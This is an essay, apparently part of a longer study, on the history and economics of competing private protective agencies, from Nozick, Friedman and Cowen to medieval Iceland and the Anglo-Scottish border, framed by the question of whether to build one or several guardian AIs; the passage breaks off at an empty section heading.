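# Competing private enforcers in history and what they suggest for several guardian AIs

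## What competing protective agencies are and what history could show about them

A protective agency is an organisation that enforces its clients' rights, by force if needed, in return for payment or support. A modern state does much the same work, but it forbids rivals inside its borders and is funded by taxes. A few theorists have long asked whether people could instead buy protection from whichever supplier they prefer. Bell (1991), in *Privately Produced Law*, names the nineteenth-century economist Gustave de Molinari as probably the first legal theorist to ask this.

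The modern debate dates from the 1970s, when the economists David Friedman and Murray Rothbard defended competing agencies and the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the competition would end in something very like a state. In 1979 Friedman published a study of medieval Iceland, which had laws and courts but no king for more than three centuries. Other writers added historical examples involving merchants, gold miners and cattlemen. Recently, people who want AI systems to keep the peace have also taken an interest in the debate, because they wonder whether to build one such system or several.

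### Making, judging and enforcing law

Polycentric law is a legal order in which several independent bodies make, judge or enforce law over the same population. The definition is broad because a body needs to do only one of these things to qualify. Bell counts the rules of clubs, churches and trade associations as privately produced law, and on that count the United States has hundreds of thousands of legal systems. These groups are not competing protective agencies, since a chess club, for example, can expel a member but cannot seize his car.

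Making law, judging cases and enforcing judgments are separate jobs, and a system can have several bodies doing one job and a single body doing another. *The Thin Boundary Between Custom and Law* (Zdybel, 2026) sorts legal orders by whether their rules grew from custom or were laid down deliberately, whether a recognised third party judges breaches, and whether a specialised body enforces the result. Medieval Iceland had explicit rules and public courts but no central enforcer, so the winner of a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself or find somebody to help him. Under colonial "customary law", the state enforced rules that came from local practice.

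Zdybel also argues that many enforcers can work under one court, but a single enforcer cannot coexist for long with many competing interpretations of the law, because everyone can see whom it punishes and takes its interpretation as the official one. If that is right, whoever gains control of enforcement also gains much of the power to judge.

Decentralised enforcement is also a broader idea than competing enforcement. Where a victim's kin may lawfully take revenge or collect damages, many families enforce the law, but they don't compete for customers. Competition requires exit, which here means that a client can switch enforcers without moving home. Moving away is an older and harder remedy. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models people who flee from one superintelligent AI to a rival, and finds that the threat of flight limits how much each AI takes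 from them. Those people have to change territory, whereas an Icelandic farmer could change chieftains and keep his farm. In Friedman's scheme, as *David Friedman's Model of Privatized Justice* points out, a person may even decline to sign with any agency.

A guardian AI is an AI system charged with enforcing a set of rules or rights among people or other AIs. Proposals for guardian AIs differ in which jobs they divide:

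- Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would put a superintelligent enforcer aboard every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star. The enforcers would number in the billions, but all would apply one code, and each would hold unchallengeable power in its own star system.
- *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* starts from a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a narrow duty to keep world peace. One variant has two of them: a Chinese system would watch the United States and its allies, and an American system would watch everybody else. Another gives the deciding, the checking and the acting to separate systems.
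- *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes an independent verifier that checks a mixed population of AI agents while they run, answers to several parties with conflicting interests, and owes those it rules against reasons and an appeal.

Only the American and Chinese pair looks much like two protective agencies. The proposal leaves open what happens when they disagree, for instance over an invasion of Taiwan, and Nozick based his prediction on that kind of disagreement.

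### Nozick's prediction and four possible outcomes

In Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), several agencies sell protection in the same area, and sooner or later two of them reach opposite verdicts in a dispute between their clients. If they fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch agencies until every district has only one. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting, or foresee that they will, and agree to obey a common court, which makes them parts of "one unified federal judicial system". In all three cases, nearly everybody in an area ends up under one system. Nozick argues that the value of protection depends on how much stronger it is than the protection other people have bought, so a weaker agency's customers have reason to leave, and each departure weakens it further.

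The path through a common court is the contentious one. Rothbard accepted that agencies would set up such courts and denied that the result was a state. For him, as *Anarchy State and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State* explains, a state needs a monopoly on force, and a set of firms that share an appeal court has none. Part of this quarrel is about words. Two people could look at the same network of agencies and call it competition or government. A more useful test is whether a new agency can open for business on the same terms as the old ones, and whether clients can still move. With that test in hand, four outcomes are worth telling apart:

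- Lasting plurality: several agencies serve the same population for generations, and clients move between them.
- Cartel: several agencies survive, but they fix terms among themselves, share out the clients or shut out newcomers.
- Territorial division: each agency has a district to itself, much as states do.
- Monopoly: one agency or ruler enforces the law over everyone.

Consolidation here means any shift of power from many enforcers to few, whether by merger, collusion, purchase or conquest.

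None of these labels shows how well people live. A lasting plurality may serve its clients badly, or serve a few well and leave out everybody else. Iceland in the early twelfth century had about 4,560 farmers with the full rights of freemen in a population of some 60,000, according to *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018). That is roughly one person in thirteen. Labourers and servants counted as followers of whichever chieftain their householder had chosen. Tenant farmers could legally choose for themselves, but a tenant whose landlord was also his chieftain was under strong economic pressure to stay with him. (Historians still disagree about how many tenants there were and how dependent they were.) So chieftains could compete hard for years over the richer farmers without doing much for anyone else.

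In Thompson's model, a patient monopolist doesn't take everything from its subjects, because it depends on what they will produce next year. Thompson still finds that people are worse off under such a monopolist than where rivals compete for them.

### Three readings of the record

Friedman and his fellow economists Bruce Benson and Peter Leeson find historical evidence that order can last without a state and that private enforcers can keep it. Friedman's reading of Iceland rests on an argument that agencies would rather bargain than fight. Econlib (2008) quotes his example of two agencies that disagree about capital punishment, where the side that feels more strongly gets its rule and gives up something in exchange. Benson argues in Mises Daily that private institutions can make and enforce law effectively and that dependence on government for it is recent, since the United States had no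 public police forces until the middle of the nineteenth century. Leeson's book *Anarchy Unbound* (2014) makes a broader case for self-governance, and Thompson cites Leeson's work in a long list of studies in which people cooperated without a state to make them. Much of that list shows only that people can cooperate without a state, which is a weaker claim than that private agencies can keep order. For example, diamond dealers who refuse to trade with a cheat are cooperating without a court order, but no protective agency is involved.

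Others expect the agencies to consolidate. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that agencies able to agree on a common court are also able to collude, and theorists of conflict add that a strong enough agency may conquer the rest. Bell advocates private law, but the history he tells fits this view rather well. In Anglo-Saxon England, surety groups of ten or twelve people guaranteed one another's conduct and paid one another's fines. Kings entered as one more supplier of enforcement. For a surcharge on the fine, a king would force a powerful defendant to face the court. Alfred, in the late ninth century, claimed the surcharge for any assault in his kingdom and was largely ignored, but his successors' claims were heeded, especially after the Norman conquest of 1066. For a time the courts of kings, towns, lords and the Church competed for cases, and a vassal could take refuge from his lord in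 the king's court. Bell says royal law mostly won because kings could subsidise their courts from taxes and had far more force. This is stronger evidence of consolidation because it comes from an advocate of private law. It is weaker evidence for Nozick's mechanism, because Bell also traces the kings' early strength to Danish invasions and the Church's blessing, neither of which came from competition among enforcers.

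A more sceptical group doubts that the record contains many protective agencies, because states or single associations did the enforcing. The legal historians Emily Kadens and Stephen Sachs have each challenged the story of the law merchant, the commercial rules that medieval traders are said to have made and enforced among themselves. Sachs stresses that the courts that heard merchants' cases largely belonged to local lords and towns. Bell reports a more general argument by the law-and-economics scholars William Landes and Richard Posner that private judges depend on state courts to back up their decisions. Bell thinks Benson has answered them, but Benson's answer relies partly on the law merchant, whose history is disputed. Gogłoza belongs only partly to this group. He accepts that Icelanders made, judged and enforced law privately, but he rejects the picture of a free market in protection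 because so few people could choose between protectors.

### Four questions for every case

The three groups often misunderstand one another because they mean different things by "private enforcer". Four questions clarify what kind of case is being discussed: did the enforcers compete for the same clients, did they use force, could clients leave, and did a state back them?

Protective agencies compete only if they seek the same clients. This excludes neighbouring lords, who divide the territory between them, and a lone association with no rival in its valley. A lone association may govern well, but its history cannot show how two such associations would treat each other.

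Whether an enforcer could use force matters because Nozick's argument depends on agencies fighting each other. Zdybel's list of ways people punish without a central enforcer ranges from gossip and shunning, through refusal to trade, to the blood feud. Bodies that can only shun cannot fight each other, so their long peace is poor evidence about whether armed bodies would stay at peace.

The Icelandic tenants show why we need to check both whether the law let clients leave and whether they could leave in practice. We also need to check this at more than one date, since a right to switch is little use once no other protector is left.

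The role of the state is the hardest to judge, because a state can shape private settlements without taking part in them. The shadow of the state is the effect that possible state enforcement has on disputes settled privately. Nozick remarked that people use state courts mainly because only the state can enforce a judgment on an unwilling party, and because it lets nobody else do so. Two arbitration firms in one city may never fight, but the police would arrest anyone from either firm who attacked the other, so their peace is almost no evidence of how agencies would behave with no police above them.

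A direct test of the theory needs enforcers who compete, use force and can lose clients, with no state behind them. Few cases come close, but those that fall short can still shed light on one part of the argument, such as how chieftains bought one another out or how much the threat of expulsion can achieve without force.

### Who chose the cases

Advocates of private law picked most of the examples. In a survey published by the Libertarian Alliance, Bell covers Iceland, the law merchant, frontier land clubs and mining camps, and commercial arbitration, and openly argues for replacing state law. Zdybel distinguishes writers who promote such institutions from those who study them with more detachment, but the second group has largely used the same examples.

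Using these cases as evidence is also somewhat circular. According to Bell, Benson reviewed many customary legal systems and found six common features, including compensation paid to victims, enforcement by the victim's side and the threat of ostracism. Bell observes that the systems that theorists propose for the future are essentially modernised versions of those six features. If the theorists drew their designs from the cases, the cases cannot also independently confirm those designs.

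The surviving sources are also selective. Gogłoza notes that Icelandic saga writers cared mostly about the larger farmers, so anyone who generalises from the sagas is using what he calls "a loaded sample". He also shows how much readers' own views affect what they find. Free-market anarchists have found a market in protection in the same centuries of Icelandic history where social anarchists have found a federation of village communes.

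Hand-picked cases can still prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. They probably make it look more common than it was, since an order in which one gang took over the others within five years would have left little to write about. Because of this bias, bad endings in the advocates' favourite cases deserve extra weight. In Iceland, their best example, the people had accepted the rule of the king of Norway by 1264.

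## The case that rival enforcers can live in peace

David Friedman argues for competing agencies with a story about a stolen television. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, a man comes home to find his set missing and calls his agency, Tannahelp. Its camera in his living room has filmed Joe Bock carrying the set out. A Tannahelp agent asks Joe to return it and pay ten dollars for the agency's trouble. When Joe denies everything, the agent warns him that six large employees will collect the set in the morning. Joe replies that his own agency, Dawn Defense, must protect him from people who break into his house.

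Dawn could send eight men to meet Tannahelp's six, but Friedman thinks the two firms would talk instead, because a fight would cost both of them money whoever won. They would have to pay their staff more for dangerous work and charge customers more, and a third firm, Murbard, could then undercut them. He therefore expects them to take the case to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp compensates Joe and Dawn. If he finds Joe guilty, Dawn stands aside while Tannahelp collects the set.

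Agencies that expected many such disputes would agree on a court beforehand. A murderer then couldn't hold out for a lenient judge, because his agency would have agreed to the court before he killed anyone. Each pair of agencies makes its own agreement, so a customer could in principle live under a different law with each of his neighbours. Friedman expects the legal codes to converge, which Ionuț Sterpan attributes in *David Friedman's Model of Privatized Justice* to the expense of negotiating separate terms with every new group.

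This arrangement doesn't require goodwill, but customers must be able to leave an agency that fights too much, and Dawn must accept the verdict when it loses. Dawn might please Joe by ignoring a verdict once and defending him, but Friedman argues that a firm known to do this will struggle to find anyone willing to arbitrate with it again.

### Bargaining over the law

Clients also disagree about what the law should be. In Friedman's capital punishment example, a court that uses the death penalty is worth $20,000 a year to one agency's customers, and a court that doesn't is worth $40,000 a year to the other's. The second agency pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty. It then raises its fees by $35,000 in total, while the first agency cuts its fees by $25,000. Each agency and each group of customers gains $5,000, for a total of $20,000. If both groups felt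 equally strongly, the agencies might use both kinds of court and assign cases at random.

Law made this way depends on what people will pay, and Friedman accepts the consequences. He predicted that heroin would be legal in New York and illegal in most other places, because the city's 100,000 addicts would pay so much to keep it legal that its other 8 million residents would each have to pay over $100 a year to outbid them. Murder would stay illegal everywhere, since people value their own lives more than would-be killers value killing them. He thinks the poor would also gain, because they could buy protection before luxuries and would get more for their money than they get from the police. That may be true of people with a little money, but people with none could not buy protection.

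The starting point for bargaining is a harder problem. Sterpan explains that the agencies should reach the efficient rule from any starting point they all know, but may never begin bargaining if the starting point is itself in dispute. The starting point also determines who pays whom. If there is no law above the agencies, each one's fallback is whatever it could get without a deal, possibly by fighting. If Tannahelp could beat Dawn easily, it could charge Dawn's customers for rules they would otherwise have had for free. The bargain might still be efficient, but the law would reflect the agencies' strength as well as their customers' preferences.

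### When fighting is cheap or the parties will not meet again

Peter Leeson sets out the underlying game in a chapter for the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). Two parties can each cooperate or cheat. A party does best if it cheats while the other cooperates, next best if both cooperate, worse if both cheat, and worst if it cooperates while the other cheats. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they keep meeting, a party that cheats gains once and then loses the other's cooperation.

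Some invented figures show how much the incentive to honour verdicts depends on the balance of force. Suppose an agency earns 3 a year while both sides honour verdicts, 5 in a year when it cheats, and 1 in each year of hostility that follows. Let *d* be the weight it puts on next year's income compared with this year's. Honouring verdicts for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so honesty pays if *d* is at least one half. If the agency is strong enough to earn 2.5 a year during hostilities, honesty pays only if *d* is at least 0.8. If it can earn 3 or more, cheating pays however much it values future income. An agency that expects to close next year also gains by cheating, even if it is no stronger than its rivals, because it has no future income to lose.

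Friedman replies to the worry about strong agencies by arguing that customers would desert them, because battles are expensive and turn clients' front yards into "free-fire zones". He compares this to a world where everyone lives in a house trailer and speaks the same language. If a French president announced conscription in that world, the whole population would leave overnight. This is a good reply if battles are long and destructive. But an agency that wins quickly, and away from its customers' property, might attract customers, as Nozick predicted. The two men disagree partly about how expensive and destructive it is to win.

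In *Conflict-Inhibiting Norms*, Leeson and Coyne acknowledge work by the economist Stergios Skaperdas and others in which expecting to meet again can make conflict more likely. The intuition is that permanently weakening a rival is worth more to a victor who will benefit from it for longer.

When two parties will not meet again, others can punish the one who cheats. Leeson's mechanism is the boycott, in which the victim tells everyone he trades with and they all refuse to deal with the cheat. This works only if the news reaches people who believe it and agree that what happened was cheating. Leeson and Coyne note that this is much harder between groups with different languages and customs. They add that strangers can still earn trust by learning the other side's language or adopting its religion, which is not worth the effort for anyone who plans to cheat once and leave. The economist Dani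 Rodrik, replying to Leeson in Cato Unbound's *The Limits of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2007), quotes Avinash Dixit's more general point that networks of trust are easy to start but increasingly hard to extend, because each newcomer is less well connected than the last.

Boycotts have a more basic weakness against people who can use force. A trader who loses his reputation is ruined because others stop dealing with him, but a robber can take what they refuse to sell him. Leeson and Coyne say that boycotts often fail to stop the strong from robbing the weak.

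### How many agencies there would be

Friedman considers collusion a more serious danger than war. The agencies would hold much of society's armed force, so they might combine and become a government. He concedes that in the end only an armed population could prevent this, but he thinks having many agencies helps a great deal. If two or three agencies covered the whole United States, a conspiracy among them might be practical. If there were 10,000, the customers of any agencies that "start acting like a government" could hire somebody else to protect them.

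The number of agencies depends on how far the cost of protecting each client falls as an agency grows. Friedman guessed that it would be nearer 10,000 than 3, because he thought police forces serving a million people were far too big to be efficient. In the America of 1973, 10,000 agencies would have had roughly 20,000 clients each. But those police forces worked inside a state that had already suppressed armed rivals. Their costs are evidence about the best size for catching burglars, but may be a poor guide to the best size for defeating a rival agency.

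In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan passed on a student's question about why states have lasted for thousands of years if economies of scale in protection are so weak. Caplan answered that early societies were too small to support more than one protection firm in any area. That firm became a government, he argued, and governments have jailed would-be competitors ever since, even though there is now room for thousands of firms. Friedman commented that economies of scale probably continue to larger sizes for violent conflict than for enforcing rights, so the outlook depends on which of the two the agencies mainly produce. This makes the argument partly circular, because peace keeps agencies small and numerous, and having many small agencies is supposed to keep the peace. A system that began with many small, peaceful agencies might well stay that way, but one that began with a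 few large armed firms has no obvious way to reach that state.

Another reader, Mike Linksvayer, doubted Caplan's explanation. If the economic case for monopoly had been weakening for so long, he would expect more exceptions than Iceland, and more recent ones.

Large numbers also make it harder to rely on repeated dealings. Ten thousand agencies make about 50 million pairs, and most pairs would seldom have a dispute. Agencies could hardly build trust pair by pair, so they would need shared courts and records of who had ignored a verdict. Friedman expects them to share courts, but the more widely they do so, the more they depend on a common organisation. Cowen's objection about collusion starts from that dependence.

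Jakub Wiśniewski (2013), in *Legal Monocentrism and the Paradox of Government*, argues that competition is still the better safeguard. The branches of a government are supposed to check one another, but they gain by cooperating against outsiders, and the government can outlaw any branch that tries to operate independently. A member of a private cartel, by contrast, can break the agreement and win customers by offering better terms. This is true of ordinary cartels, but it is true of armed ones only until they are strong enough to treat a defector as a criminal.

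Friedman concludes only that competing agencies should be "reasonably stable against internal threats" once people across a large area have come to accept them. His standard is whether a seizure of power would be less likely than it is now. Soldiers and police could already take over most countries, and he thinks mainly their own sense of what is right and practical stops them. He adds that people who rise by pleasing customers are less likely to want power than politicians and generals are. But the restraint he describes comes from shared beliefs about legitimate force, which a society would need under either system.

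### The logic of feud law

Friedman invented Tannahelp, but he has also studied real societies where private people enforced the law. Under feud law, the threat of lawful retaliation by the victim's side makes offenders pay compensation. You wrong me, I demand payment, and I threaten to harm you if you refuse. If you believe me and would rather pay than suffer the harm, you pay and the matter ends without retaliation.

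An extortionist can make the same threat as someone who has been wronged. In *Feud Law*, Friedman therefore begins with a requirement that he calls "right makes might": my threat must be more believable when you really have wronged me. Bystanders make it more believable by backing the side that is in the right. Among the Romanichal, the largest Romani group in Britain, if you have broken the community's rules and refused to pay, my friends will back me and yours will not back you. In Iceland and Somaliland, potential allies learn from a court's verdict which side to join. So feud law needs a shared view of who is in the right and enough uncommitted people to act on that view. If everyone sides with their own relatives, the larger family wins whether or not it is in the right.

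The avenger must also be willing to act. Retaliation is dangerous and cannot undo the original wrong, so a calculating victim might let the matter drop, and an offender who expected that would not pay. Friedman thinks vengefulness solves this problem, because a man known to retaliate in anger, even when the risk is foolish, is less likely to be wronged in the first place. A man who lets an injury pass also loses status and marks himself as an easy target. If a man is murdered, his relatives inherit the claim. They may collect money by pursuing it, and they deter anyone who is thinking of killing another of them.

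An old man without allies cannot threaten anyone. Icelanders let him transfer his claim to somebody stronger. Before any dispute arises, Somalis join groups whose members share the duty to help and the compensation. Both methods give strong people a reason to take up a weak person's case, but he still needs a claim worth taking over or a group that will accept him.

Finally, people must be able to stop fighting. A man who believes he did nothing wrong will be reluctant to pay, partly because paying under threat invites more threats. If both sides accept a respected arbitrator, the loser can pay without looking weak, and if he refuses, he makes an enemy of the arbitrator too. When feuding gets out of control, Somali clans can also agree to raise the compensation for a killing.

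Friedman thinks feuds are less bloody than their reputation suggests, and gives the example of the Hatfields and McCoys in nineteenth-century Appalachia. In 1882, three McCoys fatally wounded a Hatfield in an election-day fight, and the Hatfields killed all three. The McCoys then went to court, and nobody died for five years, until a new governor of Kentucky revived the case. This corrects the legend, but it is weak evidence for feud law, because both families repeatedly took their quarrels to state courts. The Albanian and Kosovan highlands also had well-established rules for feuding, yet a reader commenting on Friedman's post mentioned a British account of the region in the early twentieth century, which reported that up to a third of adult men in some areas died in revenge killings.

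When families avenge their members, no single body has to punish everyone. The same would be true of Friedman's agencies, although they would compete for clients and families do not.

### Why anyone would join in

Bruce Benson argues that people help to enforce customary law out of reciprocity. I respect your property because I want you to respect mine, and I help you recover a stolen cow because I may need your help next year. Someone who refuses to help, or who ignores a judgment against him, loses his neighbours' support. On this account, people recognise a law because they gain from it, and no ruler has to impose it. Benson finds similar arrangements in societies that had no contact with one another. Bell reports that these include the Yurok of northern California and the Ifugao of northern Luzon in the Philippines.

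Reciprocity weakens when one party does not need the other's help. In *Anarchy Bound* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Benson writes that if someone has a clear advantage in violence, his weaker neighbours may pay him tribute because that leaves them richer than fighting would. He leaves them some property so they keep producing, hires other specialists in violence and expands. If his racket grows into a state, the tribute becomes taxation. Benson advocates private law, yet he describes almost the same route to a single ruler as its critics do. He and the critics differ mainly in how often they expect someone to gain such an advantage.

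Leeson is more hopeful about violent people. He argues that self-interest tempts people to rob one another but also gives them a reason to invent rules that stop it, and that they gain more from such rules when the danger is worse. He therefore expects private solutions to violence to be more likely than private solutions to fraud. This last step is doubtful, because greater danger gives people more reason to look for a solution but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

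Leeson's example of a solution that did exist comes from late nineteenth-century Angola. Armed caravans travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European buyers, and when they could, they robbed the villagers who produced these goods. The villagers responded by leaving the goods unharvested, so that raiders found little to steal, and by offering to deliver later if the caravans paid in advance. A caravan that had paid needed its debtors alive and healthy, so it had a reason to protect them from other caravans. Leeson reports that most of these dealings were peaceful.

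This answers the problem of an opponent who can win with few losses, because the villagers made winning worthless. It worked because they could leave their wealth in the forest. It also left all the force with the caravans, which could punish a villager who failed to deliver, while the villager had little recourse against them.

Leeson and Coyne's other examples include the Caribbean pirates of the early eighteenth century. Crews averaged about 80 men and wrote down rules against stealing from one another and fighting on board. They elected both a captain and a quartermaster, and gave the power to punish to the quartermaster. Violent men can evidently govern themselves, but each crew had only one enforcer, so the example doesn't show whether rival enforcers can live in peace.

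### The Anglo-Scottish border

Leeson's most detailed case does involve hostile groups. Between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, families on the border between England and Scotland lived partly by reiving, or raiding for cattle and other goods, often with arson and murder. The border country had six districts called marches, three on each side, and each king appointed a warden for every march on his side. Neither kingdom's ordinary law reached across the border, so an Englishman robbed by a Scot could not simply take him to an English court.

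The borderers used a separate body of law for such cases, the *leges marchiarum*, or laws of the marches. It banned murder, maiming and theft across the border, and punished offenders mostly with fines or by handing them over to their victims, who could ransom them. Under a rule called trod, a victim could also pursue thieves into the other kingdom himself and kill them if he caught them with the goods, but he had to announce his purpose to the people he met. According to reivers.info, a popular history site, an immediate pursuit with hound and horn was a "hot trod", and a "cold trod" could follow within six days.

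Other complaints went to a monthly meeting called a day of truce. The wardens announced the date in market towns, and victims filed bills of complaint against people across the border. The English chose six Scottish jurors and the Scots chose six English ones, which gave each side some control over who judged its claims. According to *March law (Anglo Scottish border)*, a countryman of the accused could also settle a case by vouching for the facts, if the parties accepted him as a referee.

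No court stood above both kingdoms to enforce the verdicts. If a guilty man did not pay, the victim could hold one of his relatives or clansmen hostage until he did. Wronged families could also challenge an offender to a duel, sometimes under a written contract that specified the weapons, or begin a deadly feud against his whole clan. Leeson argues that fear of these feuds deterred people from killing.

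The two crowns appointed the wardens, who organised the days of truce and sometimes delivered the hostages, and they eventually wrote the border laws into treaties. Leeson discusses the treaties in a footnote to his chapter for the Institute of Economic Affairs. He argues that they rested on older custom, that wardens mostly acted informally, and that the kingdoms themselves had no higher authority to make them keep their promises. The last point is sound, but it makes the case an example of two territorial rulers managing a shared frontier. A borderer could not choose between their wardens as Tannahelp's customers could choose between agencies.

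It is also unclear how hostile the two sides were to each other. In *The Laws of Lawlessness*, Leeson (2009) presents the borderers as two social groups constantly at war, and his argument that avowed enemies can govern themselves depends on this. Yet in the earlier chapter he writes that they hardly recognised their official countries and belonged to clans that stretched across the border. *Border reivers* likewise describes raiders who attacked both English and Scottish victims. If many borderers had relatives and allies on the other side, the system could draw on more ordinary social ties than Leeson's account suggests.

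It is also hard to tell how well the system worked. Leeson and Coyne admit that it did not come close to eliminating violence, and they call it successful because the borderers did not annihilate one another. That is a low standard, and people with no border law might have met it too. Evidence from the system's last days suggests that royal authority mattered. Clan Irving's *Border Reivers*, a clan history, says that an especially violent outbreak of raiding followed Elizabeth I's death in 1603 because people found it convenient to believe that a kingdom's laws lapsed until the next ruler was proclaimed. If this account is accurate, fear of the crown had been restraining them alongside fear of feud. James VI of Scotland then inherited the English throne and abolished border law. Enforcement on both sides passed to one ruler through inheritance, without a conquest or a buyout.

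## The case that rival enforcers collude or conquer

On the Anglo-Scottish border, one enforcer replaced two because the Scottish king happened to inherit the English throne. Critics of competing agencies expect consolidation even without that kind of luck. Some think the agencies will make agreements with one another and shut everyone else out. Others think the strongest agency will defeat the rest or make them submit. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, so a society could be safe from one danger and still be exposed to the other.

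### Cowen's argument about networks

Tyler Cowen made the argument about collusion in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). It turns on why most cartels fail. If all the supermarkets in a town agree to raise their prices, each of them gains by quietly selling for less, and a new supermarket can open and take their customers. Neither the cheat nor the newcomer needs any help from the others. Cowen thinks protection is different, and his argument has four steps:

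1. Agencies need agreements with each other. Clients want verdicts that the other side's agency will accept, so an agency that its rivals ignore has little to sell. Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, calls protection a "network industry" for this reason.
2. The network must be able to punish renegades. Some agency will sooner or later refuse to accept a verdict against its client, and the others must then cut it off or subdue it.
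3. The same punishments work on competitors. The network can refuse to settle disputes with a newcomer, or with a member that sells below the agreed price, and clients will then desert that agency.
4. Members who no longer fear cheats or newcomers can fix prices. They can then divide the country into exclusive territories and collect taxes. Between them they own most of the weapons, so the network has become a government.

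Cowen complains that advocates of private law inconsistently expect agencies to cooperate when this keeps the peace and to be incapable of cooperating when it would raise prices. *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan 1993) quotes Cowen's own view from the original article: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

Friedman disputes the second step. He thinks nobody needs to punish a renegade agency, because it would have to settle its disputes by fighting and would lose its customers. Cowen answers that a renegade might attract customers by promising never to hand them over for trial, however guilty they were. He thinks such a firm would fail only if other agencies attacked or boycotted it. But the promise would appeal mostly to people who expected to be guilty, and defending them would be expensive. Friedman is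 probably right that the market would deal with many renegades. Cowen needs only a few to survive, because agencies would have to prepare for those few and could use the same preparations equally well against competitors.

### Agreements made pair by pair

Friedman (1994) replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good*. Mises Wire's *Does Cartelization Threaten the Feasibility of Anarcho-Capitalism?* summarises one of his arguments, which concerns the first step of Cowen's argument. Each agency needs an agreement with every rival in its area, but the agencies don't all have to draw up binding rules together. A city with 20 agencies would have up to 190 separate agreements and no committee that could vote to expel anyone. If one agency refused to deal with a newcomer, the other 19 still could.

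Caplan gives some reasons to expect this pattern, though he calls his points speculative. Most crime is local, so twenty agencies in Los Angeles would have many disputes with one another and very few with agencies in Boston. Any network would probably be local too. Credit card companies need a central organisation because they process hundreds of millions of nearly identical payments. Criminal cases are fewer and more varied, so two agencies might as well settle each one directly. An agency that lost its agreements could also keep selling its other services, such as patrolling streets, guarding buildings and walking people home.

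Cowen doesn't think local networks solve the problem. He considers a cartel that covers only one city to be a small government, and he expects small governments to merge over time. "Rather than a united Europe, we will have the Swiss confederacy," he writes. He also thinks Friedman is wrong to rely on the number of agencies being in the thousands. Cowen points out that there are already very many police forces and local governments, and they collude anyway. This comparison is rather weak, since most of them answer to the same higher authorities and were never independent. But he has a good underlying point that we should count the bodies that can make a final decision. If 10,000 agencies send their hardest cases to the same three courts, we should count the three courts.

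Friedman's two defences are also in some tension. Thousands of agencies could hardly manage without shared courts and records, so pairwise agreements work best when there are few agencies, but a small number of agencies can conspire more easily.

Having many agencies may also protect less against collusion than having many firms does in other industries. *Not from Concentrate*, by Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, studies industries where firms compete for contracts and then share the work, for example through subcontracting. They argue that such firms have powerful ways to reward or punish one another, so low concentration does not reliably prevent collusion. The paper does not discuss protection agencies, but Cowen's agencies fit its description of these industries.

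### Cooperation that enforces itself

Caplan's most important reply concerns the third step, and distinguishes boycotts of violent firms from boycotts of cheap ones. You avoid a violent firm for your own sake, because dealing with it may get you or your employees killed. But if you avoid a firm that is merely cheap, you lose a profitable trade and the benefit goes to the whole industry. A network could therefore succeed in boycotting violent firms but fail to boycott cheap ones.

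In *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) built a fuller argument on this difference, which they describe as self-enforcing versus non-self-enforcing cooperation. Two tables with invented payoffs illustrate it. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to an agency called Able and the second is the payoff to its rival, Baker.

**Settling a dispute**

| | Baker arbitrates | Baker fights |
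|---|---|---|
| **Able arbitrates** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Able fights** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Baker is willing to arbitrate, Able gets 3 by arbitrating too and only 1 by fighting. The same is true for Baker, so once both are arbitrating, neither wants to stop and nobody has to police them. But if each expects the other to fight, both will fight.

**Keeping prices high**

| | Baker keeps the price up | Baker undercuts |
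|---|---|---|
| **Able keeps the price up** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Able undercuts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This second game is a prisoner's dilemma, like Leeson's game of cooperating and cheating, because Able gains by undercutting no matter what Baker does. The cartel lasts only if somebody punishes members who cheat, and each member would rather leave that to the others.

If the tables describe the two situations correctly, Caplan and Stringham have answered Cowen. But the first table makes the questionable assumption that an agency never gains by rejecting a verdict. An agency that has just lost an important case might gain a good deal by rejecting that one verdict, and arbitration would then be a prisoner's dilemma, like price-fixing. Leeson explains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by the prospect of future dealings, which can also sustain a cartel.

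The remaining difference between price-fixing and arbitration is how easy cheating is to see. Everyone notices when an agency defies a court, but a secret discount is harder to spot. Because agencies would sell such varied services, one could also charge the official price and offer more guards for the money. I therefore expect price-fixing to break down more often than arbitration, a weaker conclusion than Caplan and Stringham's.

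### Credit cards and clearinghouses

Caplan and Stringham also look at real networks, before and after the arrival of antitrust law. Visa and MasterCard were non-profit associations with thousands of member banks. A bank couldn't easily launch a card alone, since it would have needed to persuade millions of shops to accept it. Yet the banks inside each association competed hard for cardholders, and the associations competed with each other and with Discover and American Express. In his earlier paper, Caplan conceded that antitrust law might explain the competition inside the associations, because Visa could have ended up in court for setting a common interest rate for its members.

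Bank clearinghouses are a better test because some operated before any antitrust law existed. Banks used a clearinghouse to settle their claims on one another, and expulsion from one suggested that a bank was unsound. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran such a system in New England. Some members found its rules too strict and its manner high-handed, and discontented bankers founded a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption. When it opened in 1858, many of the Suffolk's clients moved to it.

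The Suffolk case shows that members of a network can desert a domineering organiser even when the market seems to have room for only one. But the Suffolk Bank had no means of coercing the new bank, and Caplan himself writes that a boycott of firms that undercut a cartel would need coercion, or at least strong ideological motives, to succeed. Protection agencies, unlike banks, supply coercion as part of their business.

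### How to keep out a newcomer

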